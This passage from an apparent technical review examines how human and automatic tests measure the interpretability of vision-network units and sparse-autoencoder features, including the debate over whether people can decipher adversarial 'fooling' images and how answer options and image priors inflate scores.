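If $q^+$ is the correct query and $q^-$ the wrong one, the predicted probability of a correct choice is

$$p=\sigma\big(\alpha\,[\Delta(q^+)-\Delta(q^-)]\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly a difference in similarity turns into confidence. If both queries resemble the strong references equally, and the weak ones equally, $p$ is 0.5. A unit's score is the average of $p$ over 20 pairs of queries. The similarity measure, DreamSim, had been trained to match human judgements of which images look alike. The researchers fitted $\alpha$ to human scores for only 5 per cent of the units in the 2023 data.

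The automatic scores had a correlation of 0.98 with the human scores across networks and 0.80 across single units. The researchers estimated that even a perfect measure would reach only about 0.82 across single units, because each human score comes from about 30 people and so includes some random variation.

They also made predictions about units that nobody had tested. In GoogLeNet and in a ResNet-50, they picked the 42 units with the highest automatic scores and the 42 with the lowest, then recruited 236 people to take the usual test. People did best on the high-scoring units and worst on the low-scoring ones, with randomly chosen units in between. This is stronger evidence than a correlation with existing data, because the researchers made the predictions before collecting the answers.

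This score made it possible to examine more than 70 million units in 835 networks. On average, units were less interpretable in networks that classified images more accurately. The 2023 experiment had found no such relationship when people used photographs, presumably because nine networks were too few to show it.

These results mostly concern photographs, which the researchers used because people had done best with them. The researchers report that the score can also be applied to optimised images, but a high score with photographs isn't evidence that an optimised image of the same unit would help anyone. In 2023, people's performance with photographs was at best moderately correlated with their performance with optimised images.

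Automatic scores can also be high for the wrong reasons. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), which examines tests of written explanations, describes shortcuts in the test data that can inflate such scores. Image-similarity scores have a comparable weakness. If the photographs that activate a unit most strongly all have a blue background, the unit could get a high score whether it responds to the sky, to water or to the birds in front of them.

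### Predicting without identifying

The similarity measure uses no concept names, yet its scores closely follow those of people. Matching images by appearance is therefore enough to solve the task, though people may solve it differently. Many of Borowski and colleagues' participants described doing something like this, mentioning colours, edges, small objects, repeated patterns and the orientation of lines. Some also ruled out the query that resembled the weakly activating references, a strategy whose effect Colin and colleagues measured in 2026.

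A simple calculation shows how far such a cue can take someone. Suppose a colour appears in a fraction $h$ of the strongly activating photographs and a fraction $f$ of the weakly activating ones. The participant chooses the query that has the colour and guesses if both or neither have it. If the two queries are drawn independently, the probability of a correct answer is

$$h(1-f)+\tfrac12\big[hf+(1-h)(1-f)\big]=\tfrac12+\tfrac12(h-f).$$

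If the colour appears in 90 per cent of the strong photographs and 20 per cent of the weak ones, the participant will be right 85 per cent of the time. That is slightly better than people did with optimised images in the first experiment, and the participant needs no idea of what the unit responds to. With less extreme photographs, the two fractions will usually be closer together. If they are 50 and 40 per cent, accuracy falls to 55 per cent. This may partly explain why scores dropped so quickly in the harder test.

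A person may also name a concept correctly and still predict badly. Someone who looks at a visualisation of Olah and colleagues' polysemantic unit and says "cat" has named one of the things it responds to. But the unit also responds to cars, and the answer "cat" doesn't help the person predict that an image of a car will activate it more than an image of a lamp. Even for a unit that responds only to dogs, knowing the concept is "dog" doesn't help predict which of two photographs of dogs will activate it more.

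Prediction and naming scores therefore can't replace each other. Prediction is the better test of what a unit will do with new photographs, but it can mislead about whether an image conveys "fork", because a metallic grey might be enough for people to pick the right query. When Borowski and colleagues looked through their trials channel by channel, they were often surprised that people had chosen the correct image and could not tell how people had done it.

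## Can people name a feature whose meaning nobody knows in advance?

Sparse-autoencoder features have no labels, so researchers who ask people to name one can't mark the answer right or wrong. Colin and colleagues (2026) instead scored descriptions for plausibility (how well they fit the feature's images) and agreement (how similar they are to one another). They compared six vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and compute a vector for each. Two of these, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, were trained to sort photographs into labelled classes. The other four are foundation models, pretrained for general use. DINOv2 and DINOv3 were trained on images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP on images paired with text. All four are about the size of ViT-B, which makes it a fairer comparison than ViT-S.

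### Pointing and describing

For each model, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the last layer and got 7,680 features (3,840 for ViT-S). They then used the same 559 photographs for every model, one for each of the broader categories behind ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and picked the three features that contributed most to a classifier's decision about each photograph. Some features were picked for several photographs, which left between 545 and 1,305 different features per model. Because the features were chosen this way, the scores apply only to features that matter for recognising ImageNet classes.

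Participants learned about each feature from a MACO image and nine photographs with heat maps. The heat maps came from RISE, a method that hides random parts of a photograph and records how the activation changes. The instructions warned that the feature might have nothing to do with the main object.

In one task, participants clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. There was no wrong option to rule out, which was a weakness the researchers had found in forced-choice tests. Let $p$ be the fraction of pixels with a lower heat-map value than the clicked one, and $p_\mu$ the same fraction for a pixel of average value. The score is

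$$s=\begin{cases}\dfrac{p}{2p_\mu} & \text{if } p<p_\mu,\\[2ex] \dfrac12+\dfrac{p-p_\mu}{2(1-p_\mu)} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The hottest pixel scores 1 and a pixel of average value scores 0.5, which Colin and colleagues call chance. But random clicking scores $0.75-p_\mu/2$ on average, where $p_\mu$ is the fraction of pixels below average, so it scores 0.5 only if half the pixels are below average. If a feature is active in one small spot and 80 per cent of the pixels are below average, random clicking scores 0.35.

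In the other task, participants described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. This task used about 300 features per model, with roughly three descriptions of each. To measure plausibility, the researchers cut a small square out of each of the nine photographs, centred on the hottest point of its heat map. CLIP turned the description $d$ and each crop $c_i$ into vectors, $T(d)$ and $I(c_i)$, and the score is their average cosine similarity:

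$$\text{plausibility}=\frac19\sum_{i=1}^{9}\cos\big(T(d),I(c_i)\big).$$

The baseline score, from pairing descriptions with crops from other features, averaged 0.19, and the best scores were around 0.35. For a rough comparison, Pach, Karthik and colleagues report in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* that ImageNet photographs had an average CLIP similarity of 0.283 to their correct class names and 0.185 to random ones.

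To measure agreement, the researchers used a language model to convert the descriptions into vectors, then averaged the cosine similarity between descriptions of the same feature. They give no baseline for this score. Two unrelated descriptions of photographs may well have some similarity, so the score is useful mainly for comparing models.

### How the six models scored

The researchers recruited about 440 people online and analysed the 377 who passed the practice trials and attention checks. These people gave about 13,400 responses, including 4,470 descriptions. The table shows medians for the first three scores, with the clicking score multiplied by 100.

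| Model | Clicking | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B on clicking, plausibility and agreement. Colin and colleagues conclude that the features of foundation models are less interpretable, and suggest that some may be "superhuman", meaning useful for the task but hard for people to understand.

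The differences in plausibility between models are significant but small. For one feature, the researchers compared two descriptions on the crops: "stingray" scored 0.261, and the more specific "stingray's bulging eyes" scored 0.29. That gap is larger than the one between the best and worst models. People's descriptions scored well above the baseline for every model, including both ViT-B and SigLIP.

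The clicking scores differ more, but they depend on the method used to make the heat maps. ViT-B stayed in first place when the researchers scored the same clicks against heat maps from another method, HSIC, but its lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4.

ViT-B's lead may also have a simpler explanation than superhuman features. ViT-B was trained on labelled classes, and the researchers took its features from just before the output. Such training favours features that match categories people already have words for. The foundation models' training did less to favour such features in their last layer, however capable the models were.

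Confidence was a poor guide to quality. Across the models, it correlated only weakly with plausibility (0.34) and agreement (0.30), so a researcher who feels sure of what a visualisation shows has little evidence that other people would say the same. DINOv2 had the highest average confidence but came last for clicking and agreement, and second to last for plausibility. Its first place for confidence means little in itself, because the models' averages differ by only 0.3 on a five-point scale.

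### Small active regions are easier to name

The best predictor of the scores was locality, the degree to which a feature's activity is concentrated in a small part of the image. Colin and colleagues measured it on the heat maps with

$$H(x)=\frac{\sqrt n-\lVert x\rVert_1/\lVert x\rVert_2}{\sqrt n-1},$$

where $x$ contains the values of the $n$ pixels. $H$ is 0 if all pixels have the same value and 1 if only one pixel is active. Across the six models, locality had a correlation of 0.91 with clicking, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement. This makes sense, because a heat map with one bright spot on a dog's ear tells people where to look, whereas a diffuse one leaves them to guess what the highlighted areas have in common.

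Scoring with small crops does not seem to explain this result, because the ranking hardly changed when the researchers used whole photographs instead. Crops could have lowered the scores of correct descriptions. If a feature responds to a whole street scene, a small crop shows only a bit of pavement, and "street" fits it badly. Lucky clicks can't explain the result either, since random clicking scores lower on features with small active regions.

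The small number of models is a bigger problem. With six, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.81 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. The correlations with locality exceed that threshold. So do the correlations between all three scores and one measure of how closely a model's broad similarity judgements match people's. The researchers acknowledge that such properties may vary together, so six models can't show which of them matters.

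For the same reason, the study is weak evidence for its claim that interpretability is unrelated to ability. All three scores correlated negatively with accuracy at classifying images and at labelling their regions, with correlations between −0.48 and −0.77. None was significant, but with six models a real trade-off could easily fail to reach significance.

### A plausible name can still be wrong

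The study does not show how much the synthetic images helped. Participants saw them together with nine photographs and nine heat maps, and no group saw them alone. In the earlier prediction tests, photographs were more useful than optimised images, so participants may have relied mostly on the photographs here too. Someone could write "stingray's bulging eyes" without looking at the synthetic image. Comparing groups that saw only the synthetic image, only the photographs, or both would show how much the synthetic image contributed.

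The plausibility score is also limited because it uses crops of the same nine photographs that participants had just seen. A description of what those photographs have in common will score well even if the feature responds to something else. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate a related problem with a unit that responds only to pets. They imagine six test images showing two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, where only the dogs and the cat activate the unit.

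| Name | Share of activating images that fit the name | Share of images fitting the name that activate the unit |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 |
| pet | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 |

If researchers look only at strongly activating images, they measure just the first column, where "animal" does as well as "pet". This leaves out the bear, which would show that "animal" is too broad. CLIP similarity is graded, so it may be higher for the more specific word, but plausibility doesn't penalise a name that also fits images to which the feature doesn't respond. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend keeping the images used to write a description separate from those used to test it.

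Agreement between people doesn't show that their description is right, because people who see the same nine photographs can easily make the same mistake. Low agreement is more informative, since at most one of several incompatible descriptions can be complete.

The version of CLIP that judged plausibility was also one of the six models tested. With CLIP as judge, CLIP's features scored highest among the four foundation models. With BLIP, another vision-language model, as judge, they scored well below those of DINOv2 and DINOv3. CLIP may have favoured its own features, though SigLIP's features came last even when SigLIP was the judge. The order of the foundation models therefore depends on the judge, but the main result is fairly safe because ViT-B beat them with all seven judges that Colin and colleagues tried.

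People may give a good name to a feature that another training run would not have found. The researchers trained a second autoencoder on each model from a different random start and looked for matching features. They found a match for 84 per cent of DINOv2's features but only about half of CLIP's and DINOv3's. Leaving out the features without a match changed the clicking scores by at most about three points, so unstable features don't explain the results. But for many of CLIP's features, it is unclear whether people were naming something in the network or something in one autoencoder.

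### Testing a name on new images

Researchers can test a name for a feature without knowing the correct one by asking people to use it to predict how strongly the feature will activate. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tried this with two features from a sparse autoencoder trained on DINOv2's activations for bird photographs. Participants saw five photographs divided into 16 squares, each marked with low, medium or high activation, and wrote down what they thought the feature was. They then marked the squares of ten new photographs themselves. The score was the correlation between their marks and the true activations.

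Most people recognised the features as branches and water, but their predictions were only moderately good, with average correlations of 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water. Gemma, given only written captions of the squares, reached 0.66 and 0.88. A correct name apparently leaves out a lot, such as how much water a square must contain to count as high.

These figures also overstate how well the participants did. The researchers started with 21 people and removed those whose descriptions of both features were missing or as vague as "an object part", which left 16. That is reasonable for comparing people with Gemma, but a measure of how often people can name a feature should count the other five as failures.

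The choice of new photographs matters too. Chiaburu and colleagues used five that strongly activated the feature and five chosen at random, which may not include a bear. Oikarinen and colleagues found that this common mixture fails their sanity checks, which test whether a score falls when a name is made much too narrow or much too broad.

In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues estimate that checking one name against a whole collection of images would cost about $600 with three raters per image. Their online raters were also wrong about 13 per cent of the time, which is a serious problem for rare concepts. If 10 of 1,000 photographs contain a lizard, a rater with that error rate will correctly mark about 9 of the 10, but will also mark about 129 photographs that have no lizard. The researchers cut the cost of their whole study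 from an estimated $108,000 to $720 by showing raters the most informative images and using a statistical model to combine the ratings. They tested names written by algorithms, but the same procedure would work for names written by people.

### Rating a feature without naming it

Other researchers have asked people only whether a feature looks meaningful. In the study by Pach and colleagues, 71 people answered 1,000 questions about which of two sets of images was more focused on a single concept. The researchers wanted to validate an automatic score, which is the average similarity $s_{nm}$ between pairs of images, weighted by how strongly both images activate the feature:

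$$\text{MS}=\frac{\sum_{n<m} a_n a_m s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m} a_n a_m}.$$

People chose the set with the higher score 82.8 per cent of the time. This fell to 56.6 per cent when the scores differed by less than 0.1 and rose to 100 per cent when they differed by more than 0.8. This is good evidence that the score reflects how alike the images look to people. But people did not have to say what the feature responds to, and a set of koala close-ups will look focused whether it responds to koalas or to grey fur.

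Chiaburu and colleagues compared a version of this score with the accuracy of Gemma's predictions over 27 combinations of model, autoencoder and dataset, and found no clear correlation. However, they divided by the number of image pairs instead of the total weight, so a feature that is rarely active gets a low score even if all its images are alike. Their result is therefore only weak evidence about the original score, or about whether focused features have useful names.

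In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) mixed sparse-autoencoder features with single units, 640 per layer. They rated each one on its own as interpretable, maybe interpretable or not interpretable, without knowing which kind it was. Sixteen people from outside the field did the same. Both groups rated the autoencoder features higher in every layer, which supports the idea that they are easier to understand than single units. Ratings were lower in the middle layers, where the researchers found features for things like the space between two objects.

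Raters also wrote a brief explanation, but the score counted only the rating. This lets the test include features that people can recognise but not describe. Kim and colleagues say that some features show a clear pattern in their images but are hard to describe briefly, and a free-naming test would count those as failures. But a rating can't be wrong in the way a name can. One of their features responds to L-shaped corners, but only when the corner falls inside a single patch of the grid into which the network divides the image. A person who wrote "corner" and rated the feature as interpretable would have seen a real pattern, and would still be surprised when the feature didn't respond to the same corner a few pixels away.

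## How much of a correct guess comes from the answer options?

Many guessing tests give people a list of answers, which makes the responses easy to score. But someone may pick "bagel" without recognising a bagel, because they see something round and golden and nothing else on the list fits.

The most detailed dispute about how much the answer options help concerns images that were not meant for people to interpret. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, used "fooling" images from Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015). An evolutionary algorithm had altered these images until a classifier confidently labelled them as familiar objects, although most people would see abstract patterns or coloured static. They are in effect feature visualisations of output classes, made by evolutionary search instead of gradient ascent.

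### Guessing the classifier's label

Zhou and Firestone told participants that a machine had given some images surprising labels, and asked them to guess those labels. About 200 people took each test. In the first, they saw each of 48 images with two labels, one from AlexNet, an early image classifier, and one chosen at random from the labels of the other 47 images. They chose AlexNet's label 74 per cent of the time.

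Zhou and Firestone saw that colour alone might explain this, since a golden blob looks more like a bagel than a pinwheel. So in the second test, they used the label that AlexNet ranked second as the foil, which for the golden blob was "pretzel". In the third, they showed all 48 labels at once. When they repeated the third test but asked only "What is this?", the results hardly changed.

The television-static images needed a different task. Eight of them stayed on the screen while labels appeared one at a time, each with five photographs of the object it named. For each label, people picked the image that matched it best.

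Zhou and Firestone reported the average score only for the first test. The other averages below come from *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020), which reanalysed the data.

| Test | Correct | Chance level | Guess-corrected score | People above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random foil | 74.2% | 50% | 0.48 | 98% |
| AlexNet's second-ranked label as foil | 61.6% | 50% | 0.23 | 91% |
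| All 48 labels, guess the machine's answer | 10.1% | 2.1% | 0.08 | 88% |
| All 48 labels, "What is this?" | 10.0% | 2.1% | 0.08 | 90% |
| Eight static images | 29.0% | 12.5% | 0.19 | 81% |

People improved over the eight trials with static images. Zhou and Firestone suggest that familiarity with such images helped, but elimination may have helped too, since someone who had already matched one image to "robin" could ignore it when the next label appeared.

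### Why nearly everyone can be above chance

The last column of the table looks much more impressive than the first. With 48 labels, almost nine in ten people did better than chance, but on average they were right about only one image in ten.

Someone who guesses at random among 48 labels for 48 images will get one right on average, so two correct answers are enough to be above chance. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with at least two correct answers and half of those with exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculated what this method would give for blindfolded participants. If $X$ is the number of correct answers, the expected share is

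$$P(X\ge 2)+\tfrac12 P(X=1)\approx 0.264+0.186=0.45.$$

The 88 per cent should therefore be compared with 45 per cent. The gap is still strong evidence that people weren't guessing at random, but we can infer little from it about how often they were right. If every participant had a 10 per cent chance of being right about each image, the same formula predicts that 98 per cent of them would score above chance. None of the 335 people in the two tests with 48 labels agreed with AlexNet on even half the images.

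The share of people who score above chance also depends on the length of the test. Suppose everyone has a 55 per cent chance of choosing correctly between two options on each trial. About 71 per cent of people will score above half in a test with 48 trials, and more than 99.9 per cent will in a test with 1,000. With enough trials, even a small effect will put nearly everyone above chance if everyone shares it.

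Counting images has the same weakness. Zhou and Firestone found above-chance agreement for 79 per cent of the images in the first test with 48 labels. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2019) pointed out in *Humans cannot decipher adversarial images* that an image needed agreement from only about five people in 200 to count as above chance.

Firestone defended the measure when he reviewed the 2020 paper, in comments that the journal eLife published with replies from Dujmović and colleagues. He compared it to testing a claim that a diet is totally ineffective. If 95 per cent of dieters lose some weight, the claim is false, even if most of them lose only a pound. An average could mislead in the opposite way if a few people lost a lot while most gained a little. He said he and Zhou had only wanted to refute the description of the images as "totally unrecognizable to human eyes".

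This defence of the measure is fair for that purpose, and the averages support the same modest conclusion. But Zhou and Firestone also described the agreement as "surprisingly universal", which a reader could easily take to mean that people usually agreed with the machine. The average is more useful for testing feature visualisations, because researchers need to know how often an image works.

Agreement varied widely between images. One of the 48 looks like a chain-link fence, and people did well on it. For 21 images, agreement was at or below chance in the test with 48 labels. On average, AlexNet's label was only the ninth or tenth most popular answer.

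### What happens when every option fits

Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were using superficial features to rule out options. To test this, they showed people ten of the 48 images with four labels each. One group saw the network's label with three random foils, and the other saw it with three foils that the researchers thought shared a visible feature with the image. For an image of a glowing orange curve, which the network labels "volcano", these foils were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp".

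People guessed correctly 49.8 per cent of the time with random foils and 28.5 per cent with competing foils, where chance is 25 per cent. The guess-corrected score fell from 0.33 to 0.05, although the images were the same. The network's own confidence in its label was above 99 per cent with all the other 999 ImageNet labels available.

A simple calculation shows how a weak cue could produce these scores. Suppose people see one feature, such as an orange curve, that fits the correct label and a fraction $f$ of all other labels. They rule out the labels it doesn't fit and guess among the rest. With $m$ options and random foils, the probability of a correct answer is

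$$p_m=\frac{1-(1-f)^m}{mf}.$$

If $f$ is one half, the cue is very vague, but $p_2$ is 75 per cent. Suppose also that people recognise the class outright on 6 per cent of trials and use the cue on the rest.

| Options | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| One random foil | 76.5% | 74.2% |
| Three random foils | 50.1% | 49.8% |
| Three foils that share the cue | 29.5% | 28.5% |
| All 48 labels | 9.9% | 10.1% |

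The match is less impressive than it looks, because the values of one half and 6 per cent were chosen to fit, and the tests with three foils used only ten of the images. People may also have chosen their answers in a more complicated way than the calculation assumes. But the calculation shows that people could score 74 per cent without recognising many of the images.

Firestone objected that the choice of foils was close to "double-dipping", because the researchers can see which labels suit an image and other people will unsurprisingly find those labels tempting too. He also pointed out that 28.5 per cent is still significantly above chance, and that the test with second-ranked labels had already shown that closer foils reduce agreement. Dujmović and colleagues acknowledged the danger of double-dipping, but replied that the second-ranked label isn't necessarily the most tempting one for people,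 since the network had almost no confidence in it.

Dujmović and colleagues accept that the result can't show how people would do with all 1,000 labels. But it does show that most of these images don't give people enough information to identify one class, even though the network classifies them with near certainty.

### Other images of the same class

Nguyen and colleagues had made five images for each class, so Dujmović and colleagues could also test different images of the same class. They asked 100 people which of the five looked most and least like the class, then tested new participants on these best and worst images, with the wrong options chosen at random. Agreement with the network was well above chance for the best images and below chance for the worst. For "tile roof", it was 75 per cent with the image from the earlier experiment and about 17 per cent with another. The network was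 equally confident about both sets.

Firestone replied that this is to be expected if some images are recognisable and others aren't, and that he and Zhou had used the published images without selecting them. He is right that the worst images can't represent the method as a whole. But the experiment shows that people recognising one image of a class is weak evidence that they would recognise another.

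A third experiment used several kinds of image and ten fixed options, so random guessing would give 10 per cent agreement. Agreement averaged 26 per cent for images made to fool networks trained on ImageNet. For images made to fool networks trained on handwritten digits, it was 13.5 per cent when the images were patterned and 10.4 per cent when they looked like noise.

A habit of answering "0" or "1" doesn't explain the small effect, although Dujmović and colleagues attribute the 13.5 per cent partly to it. Each digit was the correct answer for one image of each kind, so someone who always answered "0" would score 10 per cent. The researchers also report that agreement was 10.2 per cent on 16 of the 20 digit images once they allowed for the habit, apparently by leaving out the zeros and ones. But about 31 per cent of answers were "0" or "1", which left 69 per cent for the other eight digits,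 so the chance level on those 16 images was 8.6 per cent.

For the fourth experiment, the researchers made their own static images by starting from random pixels and using gradients to adjust them until a network was more than 99 per cent confident. People saw three images at a time and picked the one that matched a label and five photographs. They scored at chance, and they did not identify any single image significantly more often than that. Firestone found this the most convincing of the experiments, though he thought the limits of human eyesight might explain it. In his own test with static images, where a close look sometimes reveals a small object near the centre, the figure was 29 per cent.

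The last experiment used 20 images that at least nine out of ten networks classified in the same way. People again did well with random foils, but with competing foils they scored below chance (25 per cent). This is unsurprising, because this time the researchers had based the competing foils on labels that 20 other people had suggested for the images. If the networks classify an image as a volcano but most people think it looks more like a lamp, "lamp" will be among the options and most people will choose it.

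### Resembling an object and looking like one

Zhou and Firestone themselves doubted that people could easily identify the classes without some idea of the options. They compared the images to a cloud that looks like a dog but that nobody mistakes for one. In a forced-choice test, people pick the option the image resembles most, and an image can resemble a bagel more than a pinwheel without looking much like either.

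Free naming isn't always the better test. In *Can you hear me now?*, Lepori and Firestone (2020) argue that much of what people perceive is incomplete or hard to report, so an insensitive test can underestimate how far human and machine perception overlap. They studied artificial speech sounds, but the argument applies to images too. Someone may be unable to name a distorted fork and still reliably choose "fork" over "spoon". If the wrong options are similar enough to the right one, that choice is good evidence that the image conveyed something specific.

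### Ruling out an option without words

Elimination also affects the prediction tests for inner units, because the weakly activating reference images show what a unit doesn't respond to. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, identified a semantic confound in this design and introduced a control to reduce it. In 2026, Colin and colleagues measured how well people could do by elimination alone. In one of their examples, the weakly activating photographs show that the unit isn't a corn detector, which is enough to solve the trial even though it is hard to say what the unit does respond to.

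They replaced the nine strongly activating photographs with ones from the middle of the unit's range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000. These contain little or no information about the feature, so people who relied on them should have scored 50 per cent. Sixty-two people tested on units from a ResNet-50 were right in 60.0 per cent of 2,480 trials (95 per cent confidence interval 58.1 to 62.0). Forty-six people tested on units from ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, were right in 53.6 per cent of 1,840 trials (51.3 to 55.9).

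In Borowski and colleagues' control without references, people scored about 50 per cent. This control could not have revealed this problem because it also removed the weakly activating images, so people had nothing to help them rule out an answer.

The different baselines can change how models rank. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues found scores of 83 per cent for ResNet-50 and 80 per cent for ViT-B/32. Colin and colleagues subtracted each model's baseline, which left 23 points for ResNet-50 and about 26 for ViT-B/32, and concluded that the order reverses.

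But subtraction is unfair to the model with the higher baseline. Even if people had answered every question correctly, ResNet-50 could have gained only 40 points, and ViT-B/32 could have gained 46.4. The guess-corrected score allows for this by dividing by the room for improvement:

$$\frac{0.83-0.60}{1-0.60}=0.575,\qquad \frac{0.80-0.536}{1-0.536}\approx 0.569.$$

The two models are nearly tied. Uncertainty in the baselines alone gives each a range of about 0.55 to 0.59, so there is no reason to rank either one first.

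Even the tie depends on the formula's assumption that recognition and elimination are independent, so that elimination is equally likely to work whether or not people recognise the feature. The table shows how the share of trials with genuine recognition changes under other assumptions.

| When elimination works | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Only when people also recognise the feature | 0.66 | 0.60 |
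| Equally often in both cases | 0.575 | 0.569 |
| Only when people don't recognise the feature | 0.46 | 0.53 |

The first row gives the original order, which the last row reverses. The experiment can't show which row is right, because people didn't say how they solved each trial. Colin and colleagues' control undermines the claim that ResNet-50 is easier to interpret, but it doesn't establish that ResNet-50 is harder to interpret.

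The control used photographs, so its baselines may not apply to optimised images, where the weakly activating references are synthetic too. In the online repetition of Borowski and colleagues' test, people scored 65 per cent with optimised images. Corrected for guessing, that score is 0.30 if chance is 50 per cent, but only about 0.13 if people can score 60 per cent by elimination alone.

### Choosing the foils

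Good foils share the target's superficial properties. Klindt and colleagues compared images at three levels (colour, perceptual structure and category), and an experimenter could choose foils at the same levels. For a tiger, a goldfish roughly matches the colour, a zebra has a similar texture, and a lion belongs to the same category. If people choose "tiger" over "goldfish" but not over "lion", they have learned more from the image than the colour orange but cannot tell which big cat it shows.

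The experimenter should match the foils (the wrong answer options) to photographs of the target, without looking at the visualisation. Nobody can then pick foils that happen to make a particular bad visualisation easier to identify, and the foils stay the same for every method in a comparison.

How similar the wrong options should be to the correct answer depends on the claim being tested. Dujmović and colleagues left out "acoustic guitar" as a wrong option for "electric guitar" because they didn't want to make the test unfairly hard. That is sensible for testing whether the image conveys a guitar, but testing whether it conveys an electric guitar requires that option. Wrong options that all come from one category also reveal the category, much like the hints given to GPT-5, so they can't test whether the image conveyed it.

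Matched foils can introduce a new clue. In the list of tiger, goldfish, zebra and lion, only the tiger clearly shares something with each of the others, so an observant participant might choose it without looking at the image. Researchers can avoid this by using a fixed set of similar concepts, with an image for each, so that every option is correct once and a foil the rest of the time. Zhou and Firestone's random foils had this advantage. Each label was correct for one of the 48 images, so a general preference for "bagel" could not have raised the average.

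The labels should also be familiar. One of the options in Dujmović and colleagues' third experiment was "lesser panda", and Firestone suspected that people avoided it because they didn't know the animal. He predicted that they would have done better with ImageNet's alternative name, "red panda", because the image had a red patch in the middle. Dujmović and colleagues replied that this would only confirm that people were guessing from colour. A familiar name that doesn't mention a colour would address both concerns.

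Careful matching can't guarantee that people will choose evenly when the image is uninformative. The eight-option trojan survey used 12.5 per cent as its chance level, although people clearly favoured some of the wrong options. The experimenter should therefore measure the chance level for each concept by showing the same options with images optimised for unrelated concepts, because wrong options may be easier to rule out for some concepts than for others.

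## How much of a correct guess comes from the image-making method?

Someone who picks "tiger" over "lion" and "zebra" has learned something from the image, but the tiger may come partly from the image prior. A prior contains no information about which concept the experimenter chose, so it can't raise the score much above chance by itself, but it can turn a weak cue into a recognisable object. If a unit responds to orange and black stripes, a generator trained on photographs will probably draw them on a tiger, where such stripes usually appear. The guesser then gives the right answer for a "tiger" unit, even if the unit would respond just as strongly to a striped scarf. The risk is greater for a feature with no known label, because there is nothing to check the image against.

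### Legibility and faithfulness

In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues describe feature visualisation as a search guided by two probabilities. One is $p(x)$, the probability of the image $x$ under the prior. The other is $p(y\mid x)$, the probability that the network assigns to the class $y$. Apart from some random noise, each step follows the gradient of

$$\epsilon_1\log p(y\mid x)+\epsilon_2\log p(x).$$

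If $\epsilon_2$ is zero, the result is usually coloured static. If it is very large, the result is a natural-looking picture that could show almost anything. Researchers choose a value in between, often by looking at the images.

*Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* measures this trade-off on a vision transformer. The researchers removed MACO's transparency mask, random crops and added noise one after another. The images' class score rose from 5.1 to 11.7, but the images became less like photographs of the class. Their distance from such photographs, measured inside a network, grew from 572 to 707.

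Making images more legible doesn't always lower activation, though. On the same network, the 2017 method did worse than MACO on both measures, with a class score of 3.2 and a distance of 673. A high class score is also an imperfect sign of faithfulness, since coloured static can produce one.

### Penalties and fixed frequencies

Penalties on rough pixels or fine detail don't add objects to an image. Nguyen and colleagues point out that these penalties make only small neighbourhoods of the image look natural, so an image for "bell pepper" may show scattered pieces instead of one whole pepper. The pieces may be scattered because the network responds to shiny green skin wherever it appears, or because the optimiser can't coordinate distant pixels. A stronger prior that produces a whole pepper makes the image look better but doesn't show which explanation is right. A researcher could cut up the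 image of the whole pepper, shuffle the pieces and measure how far the activation falls.

MACO adds a little more. In an image described as a sum of waves, each wave has a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). On newer networks, the 2017 method puts much more energy into the fine waves than photographs have. MACO fixes every magnitude $r$ at its average over a large set of photographs and searches only over the phases $\varphi$:

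$$\varphi^*=\arg\max_{\varphi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[a\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(re^{i\varphi}))\big)\Big].$$

Here $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the waves back into an image, and $\tau$ is a random crop with added noise. People recognise objects mainly by phase, so the network still determines most of what a guesser would recognise. In the prediction test with covered photographs, MACO images also helped people more than the 2017 method's images did.

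MACO's constraint can hide some features. A unit that responds to fine wire mesh might need a lot of energy at one high spatial frequency, but MACO allows only as much as the average photograph has there. The MACO paper acknowledges that an informative image may have to depart from the natural spectrum, for example to reveal an unwanted feature the network has learned.

### Matching the statistics of chosen photographs

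Görgün and colleagues take much more from photographs. For each channel in several layers, their method, VITAL, sorts the activations of the new image by size, does the same for 50 reference photographs, and reduces

$$\frac1P\sum_{i=1}^{P}\big(z_{(i)}-\bar z'_{(i)}\big)^2,$$

where $z_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th of the $P$ sorted activations in the new image and $\bar z'_{(i)}$ is the average of the $i$-th values in the references. Sorting discards positions, so VITAL copies how much of each pattern the photographs contain but leaves the layout open.

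When the target is an output class, VITAL uses random photographs with that label as references, and its objective doesn't include the class unit's own activation. For "espresso", the image therefore shows how the earlier layers represent photographs of espresso, which may differ from what drives the "espresso" output. In the network with the planted fork, VITAL would copy the statistics of photographs labelled "cicada", so nothing would lead it to the trigger unless some of those photographs contained forks.

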